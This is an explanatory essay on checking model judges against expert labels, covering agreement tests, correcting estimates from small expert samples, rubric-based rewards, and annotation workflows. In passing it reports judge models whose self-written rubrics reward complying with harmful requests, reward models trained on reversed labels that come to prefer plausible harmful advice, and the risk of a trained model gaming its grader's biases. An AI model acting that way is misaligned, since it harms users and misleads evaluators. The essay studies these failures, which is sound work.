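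The standard version of the test is weak when one label is rare. If three experts agree that 5 of 100 answers are harmful, a model that calls everything safe has a rate of 0.95 against their 1.00. The test's allowance lets it beat all three experts, even at the smaller value used for crowd workers. Something similar happened with SummEval, a set of scored news summaries. Annotators gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave the top score most of the time, so it passed on that criterion, even though its scores across all the criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. This is a flaw for anyone looking for the inconsistent summaries, but Calderon and colleagues see it as a nuance that correlation misses. They also offer a version of the test that reweights the items to allow for unbalanced labels, which is the one to use for rare harms.

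The allowance also lets a model pass when the experts' labels are random. When ε is zero, models should fail if the annotators disagree a great deal, as Calderon and colleagues expect, because noisy labels make it hard to show that the model is better. But if ε is 0.2 and three experts and a model all label 100 answers by tossing a coin, the model will pass more than nine times out of ten, because neither side is closer to the others on average and a gap of about zero is comfortably below 0.2. A pass therefore means little unless the experts agree with one another well above chance.

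Testing many models also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' work in economics and medicine. For 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but there were about 56 combinations per criterion, and only 42% of all combinations passed. The researchers describe the figure of 90 as an upper bound, and a developer who wants to use the best combination should test it again on new items.

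The test also needs enough labels from each annotator. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the individual comparisons had almost no chance of reaching significance. *AltRA-Test* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a panel that includes the model agrees almost as well as an all-human panel, which works even if different people label different items. Neither test can detect an error that the model shares with all the experts, such as following an outdated guideline, because both use the experts' labels as the standard.

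### A stricter test based on kappa

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied a two-step test to 54 model judges. The judges scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers, and three professionals did the same for each answer. The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the professionals' average, and 36 judges passed.

A judge can correlate highly with the professionals while being consistently harsher or more lenient than they are, so the second step uses kappa. Han and colleagues calculated each judge's kappa with each professional separately and averaged the three results. They then measured how many standard deviations this average was from the professionals' average kappa with one another. They called 23 judges within one standard deviation "human-like" and four judges above that range "super-consistent".

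This test would catch the model that calls everything safe, because its kappa is 0. It has no allowance for cost either. But the standard deviation comes from only three people, so it depends heavily on who they were, and labelling more answers wouldn't change that. If all three happened to agree with one another equally well, the standard deviation would be close to zero and almost any model would fall outside the range.

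The published categories also overstate small differences. One "super-consistent" judge had a kappa of 0.804, only 0.003 above the professionals' kappa with one another. Llama 3.1 70B scored above the human average with a kappa of 0.798, so that average must have been lower than the professionals' 0.801. Han and colleagues mention an average that changes with the model in the group, which may explain this.

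The result also applies only to checking answers against a reference, the kind of judging that models do best. It is not evidence that the same 27 judges could replace a physician who has no answer key.

### Agreement on the wrong quality

Both tests assume that the human labels measure the intended quality. Chehbouni and colleagues question this assumption using measurement theory, which social scientists use to check whether a score captures an abstract idea such as democracy or intelligence. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it reflects the intended concept. Agreement between a model and experts is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing give similar results. This agreement is informative only if one of the two measures is already known to be valid.

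Their main example is fluency in SummEval. The original annotators received a definition of fluency, saw five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Three later papers tested models against these scores. One gave its model no definition, one wrote its own, and one used the original but described the lowest score as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The papers also used different scales and showed the models one or two summaries at a time. A high correlation in such a study shows that the two sets of scores go up and down together, but not that either set measures fluency.

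Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which models confused separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by damaging a summary's grammar without changing its content, then checking that the fluency score falls and the relevance score doesn't. Predictive validity is harder to test but more important in medicine. A safety score should predict which answers lead patients to do something dangerous, and agreement with a panel doesn't show that it does.

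The critique applies equally to experts' and models' scores, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer experts. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for model judges, recommends comparing the likely effects of a misleading evaluation with those of plausible alternatives. An imperfect model may still be the better choice when the alternative is a tired physician with a vague rubric.

### Correcting a rate with a small expert sample

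Sometimes nobody needs every label to be right. A developer may only want to know how often an assistant gives harmful answers, and a method called prediction-powered inference can estimate this from many model labels and a few expert ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

corrected rate = model's rate on the large set + (experts' rate − model's rate on the sample)

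Suppose a model labels 4% of 10,000 answers harmful. Experts and the model then both label another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the experts' rate is three percentage points higher than the model's. The corrected estimate is 4% + 3% = 7%.

The standard error has two parts:

SE = √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is 500, N is 10,000, and a difference is the expert's label minus the model's, with harmful as 1 and safe as 0. The three-point gap alone is not enough to calculate the variance of the differences, because it reflects the model's misses minus its false alarms. If the experts flag 35 of the 500 answers and the model flags 20, missing 20 of the experts' 35 and raising five false alarms, the differences have a variance of 25/500 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The model's labels have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The standard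 error is √(0.0491/500 + 0.0384/10,000), or 1.0 percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 9%.

Other mixtures of errors give the same estimate with a different standard error:

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 4% | 0.2 points |
| Experts' 500 labels alone | 7% | 1.1 points |
| Corrected, with 15 misses and no false alarms | 7% | 0.8 points |
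| Corrected, with 20 misses and 5 false alarms | 7% | 1.0 points |
| Corrected, with 30 misses and 15 false alarms | 7% | 1.3 points |

The uncorrected estimate looks the most precise but is far too low. In the last row, the model makes so many mistakes that the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they predict the experts' labels poorly.

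The correction assumes nothing about how good the model is, but the sample that experts label must represent the large set. If the developer sends experts only the answers that look suspicious, and treats them as a random sample, the three-point gap will be wrong for the other answers. It may also be wrong for a different assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than measuring one, because a judge's errors may differ between them. The same caution applies to methods like the one in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which instead uses how often the judge flags truly positive and truly negative cases.

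### How many expert labels the correction can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no better than the model it judges, a correction of this kind can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, no matter how many model labels are added.

The proof first shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the expert labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. It then shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good answer, so the limit in that case is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

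A judge that approves everything illustrates the second condition. If 90% of a model's answers are good, this judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time without reading any answers. A judge that reads the answers but agrees with the experts no more often makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers. If it catches all 10 bad answers in every 100 but also rejects 10 good ones, its ρ² is 0.44, and a developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 556.

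The theorem assumes that each answer is either good or bad, that experts label a simple random sample, and that the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues also extended the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four.

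A judge that meets this condition may still do little to reduce the number of expert labels needed. In the harmful-answer example, 93% of answers are safe. A judge that misses 20 harmful answers and wrongly flags five safe ones out of 500 agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but even unlimited labels from it could cut the number of expert labels by only about 30%. Experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons showed similarly modest reductions. With yes-or-no verdicts, the number of expert labels could be more than halved only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

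The correction is needed even when agreement is high. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can overstate one model's score by up to 15 points and understate another's by as much. Without further assumptions, developers could trust its ranking of two models only if the models' true scores differed by more than 30 points.

A judge may get around the limit when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, as when the judge compares a summary with a patient's record. A specially trained judge may also get around it by being better at its narrow task than the model it judges. The limit is tightest for new models on hard questions, where expert labels are also most expensive.

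### Items with no single right label

The correction treats every expert label as true. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which count ambiguous texts once as negative and once as positive. If 10% of texts are clearly threats and another 12% are ambiguous, the share of threats lies between 10% and 22%.

Researchers can do this without reading every text. They have several models label the whole collection and provisionally mark a text as ambiguous if the models disagree about it. They then read a random sample, decide which of those texts really are ambiguous, and use the difference between their judgments and the provisional marks to correct the bounds. This applies the logic of prediction-powered inference to ambiguity.

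Nakamura and colleagues tried the method on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, to test whether permanent members of the Security Council and small island states were more or less likely than others to present climate change as a security issue. They judged 24 of a random sample of 200 passages to be ambiguous. Relabeling one passage changes the estimated difference between groups by a known amount, so they found each bound by giving every ambiguous passage the label that moved the estimate furthest in that direction. Within these bounds, an estimated difference could change sign. A standard correction based on the majority human label gave a much narrower interval because it assumed that each passage had one right label.

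The bounds assume that every ambiguous text belongs on the side that moves the estimate furthest, which is unlikely. Their width also depends on who decides what counts as ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, since missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow, but a cautious reviewer could easily make the range too wide to be useful. Still, when experts disagree about standards, as the psychiatrists who scored disclaimers did, reporting a wide range is more honest than reporting a precise average.

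### Why the individual labels stay wrong

Correcting the average does not change the individual labels. In the harmful-answer example, the model flagged 400 of the 10,000 answers. If its error rates in the sample hold for the whole set, about 100 of those 400 are safe, and about 400 of the 9,600 it labeled safe are harmful. The corrected total of 700 harmful answers is right, but a safety classifier trained on the 10,000 labels would still learn from about 400 harmful answers marked safe.

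Adding three points to every answer's score would not help, because the answers would stay in the same order. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can also correct the coefficients of a logistic regression, so a developer could use it to fit a simple classifier despite the bad labels. Their guarantee for such models covers convex problems, where any minimum of the training error is the lowest one, and training a large neural network is not convex. To repair the labels themselves, someone has to find the 500 or so mistakes among 10,000 answers, and the corrected average does not show where they are.

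## Training on model labels and on expert criteria

Correcting an average does not fix the wrong labels in the training data, so developers who want better labels have to use their experts earlier. They can have experts write rubrics for a model to apply, since a rubric written once for a question can be used to score any number of answers to it. They can also send experts only the items that are hard for models, or have experts settle the instructions before anyone labels at scale.

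### Experts write the criteria and a model checks them

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could earn. Some criteria carry negative points, so a dangerous statement can cancel out several good ones.

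*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used the same grading method and grader on cases from online medical communities. Two physicians checked the grader's verdicts on 292 criteria from 50 cases. Macro F1 was 0.76 between the grader and the physicians and 0.89 between the two physicians. If the grader and the physicians marked criteria as met at about the same rate, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.52 and 0.78, so the grader was a good deal less reliable than a second physician.

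The grader still seemed better than a model judge that gave each answer one overall score. The grader's case scores correlated at 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the judge's overall scores. With only 50 cases, the first correlation could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A small Qwen3 model wrote the LiveMedBench criteria from physicians' online replies to patients. The two physicians who reviewed the criteria accepted 96% and 91% of them as accurate and relevant. This method produces mostly valid criteria with little extra work from physicians, but reviewing criteria one at a time can't reveal missing ones, such as a criterion for a warning that the original reply left out.

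### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal. Their method has four steps:

1. A strong model writes a rubric for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the prompt.
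3. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each answer against the rubric.
4. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

In the explicit version of step 3, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall.

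One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of adding up points. A patient with severely acidic blood needs sodium bicarbonate, and the reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the right dose), three important ones (the steps of the calculation, the patient's data and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit), an optional one and a pitfall (ignoring the risk of overcorrection). The weights add up to 5.3.

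Suppose one answer recommends 500 units but does everything else well. It loses only the weight for the dose and scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A second answer recommends 150 units, explains why the correction should be partial and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation. It scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. Training on these rewards would favour the first answer, although it more than triples the dose. Large negative weights like HealthBench's could prevent this if the rubric's writer anticipates the mistake.

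In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This could catch the overdose, but it relies on the judge to weigh the criteria, which GPT-4o did badly when it marked the Polish procurement exam. The implicit version still did best overall, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a single score without a rubric.

To find out how much the source of the criteria matters, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

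| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The paper says that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat the overall score with a reference, but its table shows a gap of 0.3 points.

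Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that expert guidance is crucial when a model writes the rubric. Their evidence is the 3.9-point gap between the model-written rubrics with and without a reference answer. In a separate comparison, however, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, nearly the same as for the human-written ones. Apparently the same set-up, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9% in one result and 37.2% in another, so differences of about a point mean little. The results suggest that expert guidance has a modest benefit.

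GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward during training and graded the main HealthBench results, so a model that learned to match its biases would score higher without giving better medical advice. The method also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. Matching a grader's biases can't explain that gain, because the questions have fixed answers. But physicians didn't compare the trained models' answers in any of the paper's evaluations.

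### When models write their own criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between human and model criteria. It used 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets covering chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety, each with a human label for the better answer. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two people drafted each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on.

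Model judges then chose the better answer under three conditions, with the following accuracy:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
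| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, and most gained about 27 points. The stronger judges gained nearly as much as the weaker ones.

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected by chance because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that were likely to mislead them. Each pair had a demanding prompt, a worse answer that looked better (for example, by being at least one and a half times as long as the other), or a record of causing faulty reasoning in model judges. The 27-point gap applies to hard cases and not to ordinary ones, because a judge that already picks the better answer 85% of the time could gain at most 15 points from any rubric.

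The selection doesn't undermine the finding that the criteria matter more than the judge's skill in applying them, at least on such pairs. Two people also judged 100 of the pairs, choosing correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini. They did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's criteria helped them a little or misled them.

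Having models write more criteria did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, versus 58.0% with its own full rubric.

The models often took a request at face value. One user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query into another format. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and which queries it covered. The model's rubric asked for particular software libraries, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a calculation based on a guess.

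The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on about 25% of the safety pairs with its own rubric and 91% with the human one. Its criteria tended to reward complying with harmful requests when the right answer was to refuse. A single general rule to prefer refusals of such requests might fix many of these cases without an expert writing criteria for each prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

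The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students, mostly from computer science and related fields. They were well qualified to write criteria for code, but the study doesn't show what criteria from physicians or lawyers would add in their fields.

The two rubric studies' results differ but are compatible. Gunjal and colleagues averaged over ordinary medical prompts, where an obvious list of points may be enough to tell good answers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues chose cases where the obvious list fails. Developers who can have only a few expert rubrics should therefore probably use them for requests with a false premise, missing information or a hidden danger. On routine questions, experts could edit a model's draft, as the specialists adapting HealthBench to Japan did.

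### What reversed labels do to a reward model

The most direct evidence on the harm from wrong labels comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). Puri and Prakash took two widely available reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B, and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers. In every pair, one answer gave sound advice and the other plausible but harmful advice, and the label deliberately favoured the harmful one.

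One pair of answers concerns a two-year-old who has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a medical professional should see the child that day to rule out conditions such as meningitis. The harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields. A different language model had written these, so the reward models could not succeed just by recognising the first one's style. The table shows how often the Llama version scored the harmful answer higher, for five of the fields and overall:

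| Field of the test pairs | Before training | After politeness training | After medical training | After financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Financial | 0% | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Legal | 0% | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight fields | 0% | 10% | 88% | 98% |

Training on medical pairs alone was therefore enough to make the reward model prefer harmful legal advice almost every time. The politeness column shows a control, which used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. Training on these pairs still made the reward model prefer harmful medical advice 22% of the time. Puri and Prakash suggest that the politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and that the harmful answers in the test were often the more reassuring ones.

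A standard test would probably have missed the problem. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the altered Llama models lost only about five points and still beat the unaltered Qwen model. Their safety scores fell by 7 and 11 points, far less than a general preference for harm would cause. They seem to have learned to prefer bad advice that sounds reasonable, the kind of error a non-expert annotator is most likely to make.

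The experiment used 1,000 labels that were all wrong. Ordinary labels are wrong less often, and the study did not test what happens when only 5% or 10% are wrong. It also did not train an assistant with the altered reward models, so the harm to users is an inference. The experiment shows that a consistent error can spread well beyond the field where it started, but not how common the error has to be for this to happen.

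How errors are distributed probably matters more than how many there are. Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong at random. For a typical pair, the best-fitting difference in reward is then 2.2, because σ(2.2) is 0.90, and the better answer still scores higher. Suppose instead that the annotator mislabels every pair where the worse answer leaves out an urgent referral, and that these pairs make up the whole 10%. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but the reward model learns to score answers without the referral higher. To notice this, a developer would need separate expert-labelled test pairs for each serious kind of mistake.

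### Sending only some items to people

Another way to save expert time is to let models label the easy items and send the rest to people. *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) tests this on search clarifications, the short menus that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. The models rated the menus from 1 to 5 for qualities such as usefulness and coverage. The reference labels came from crowd workers, not domain experts.

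Four models labelled each item and stated how confident they were. The system accepted their combined label if their confidence was high on average and similar across the models, and otherwise sent the item to a person. The researchers set the cut-offs for each task using a tenth of the data, so that the final labels would have a weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with the crowd's labels. The system reduced human effort by 24% to 45%, depending on the task, and the paper reports no considerable loss of quality.

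That conclusion is too generous because of how the study scored the system. When an item went to a person, it received the existing crowd label, which the study also counted as correct, so those items could not be wrong. On the task with the 45% saving, 239 of the 1,034 final labels differed from the crowd's. All 239 must be among the roughly 465 labels that the system accepted from the models, so about half of the accepted labels were wrong. The same calculation gives a similar result for rating overall quality, where the saving was 26%.

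Most of the wrong labels on the first task were off by only one point, and the models were old and fairly weak. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes. But a high overall score after routing can hide poor labels among the items that nobody checked, so developers should measure the accuracy of those labels separately. Routing also misses errors that models share.

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several models label tutoring sessions with the same codebook, and their disagreements help determine which cases experts label. The experts' labels then inform a revision of the codebook. If the revision works, one expert decision can improve many labels. The revision could also correct an error that the models share, as long as the faulty rule behind it makes them disagree on some other item.

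### Calibrating the experts and the judge

The quality of criteria and reference labels depends on the process that produces them. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters organises expert annotation for a model specialised in legal, tax and news work. The company first hires experts by narrow speciality, since a tax lawyer may be no better than a novice at judging a question about securities.

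Before any expert sees the instructions, a language model helps draft them and check them for common faults, such as vague definitions, unclear scales and missing rules for borderline cases. The paper cites a review that found at least one such fault in 77% of the published human evaluation guidelines it examined.

The experts then label a small batch of cases that the team chose to be varied and difficult. They work separately at first, so that nobody adopts a colleague's view, and then discuss their differences. The experts label the full set after the team updates the instructions. The team measures agreement, sends the disputed items back for discussion, and has a neutral expert settle any deadlock. It also adds patterns in the disagreements to the model judge's criteria.

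Measuring agreement before settling the disputes is a sensible rule, because settling them necessarily raises agreement. The appendix that describes the workflow calls it effective but gives no agreement figures from before and after its use. The workflow also returns only disputed items to the experts, so it would miss a mistake that they all made. Settling on one answer suits a tax law question better than a question like the one that divided the psychiatrists.

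Teams can calibrate a model judge in much the same way. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, turns experts' editorial guidelines into instructions for a judge. After each round, the developers look for areas where the judge and the experts disagree, and a coding agent proposes changes to the instructions. They stop when agreement levels off or reaches a target.

A team risks tuning the judge to the same examples it later uses to test it. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, refined its judge's prompt using the same 300 conversations on which it reported the judge's agreement with settled labels. That agreement was 0.89 for logic and 0.70 for realism. The human annotators' agreement with each other, before experts settled their disputes, was 0.75 and 0.71. The judge scored higher on logic, but only the judge had the advantages of this tuning and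 of being compared with settled labels. Testing it on new expert labels that nobody has used for tuning would give a fairer result.

Thomson's developers put the total cost of development at about $40 million, including staff, computing, outside vendors and payments to domain experts, but do not say how much went to the experts. The final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000 in computing. Besides labeling, experts objected to flaws in plans for collecting data and proposed new training tasks, and experts are named as co-authors of two of the resulting datasets.
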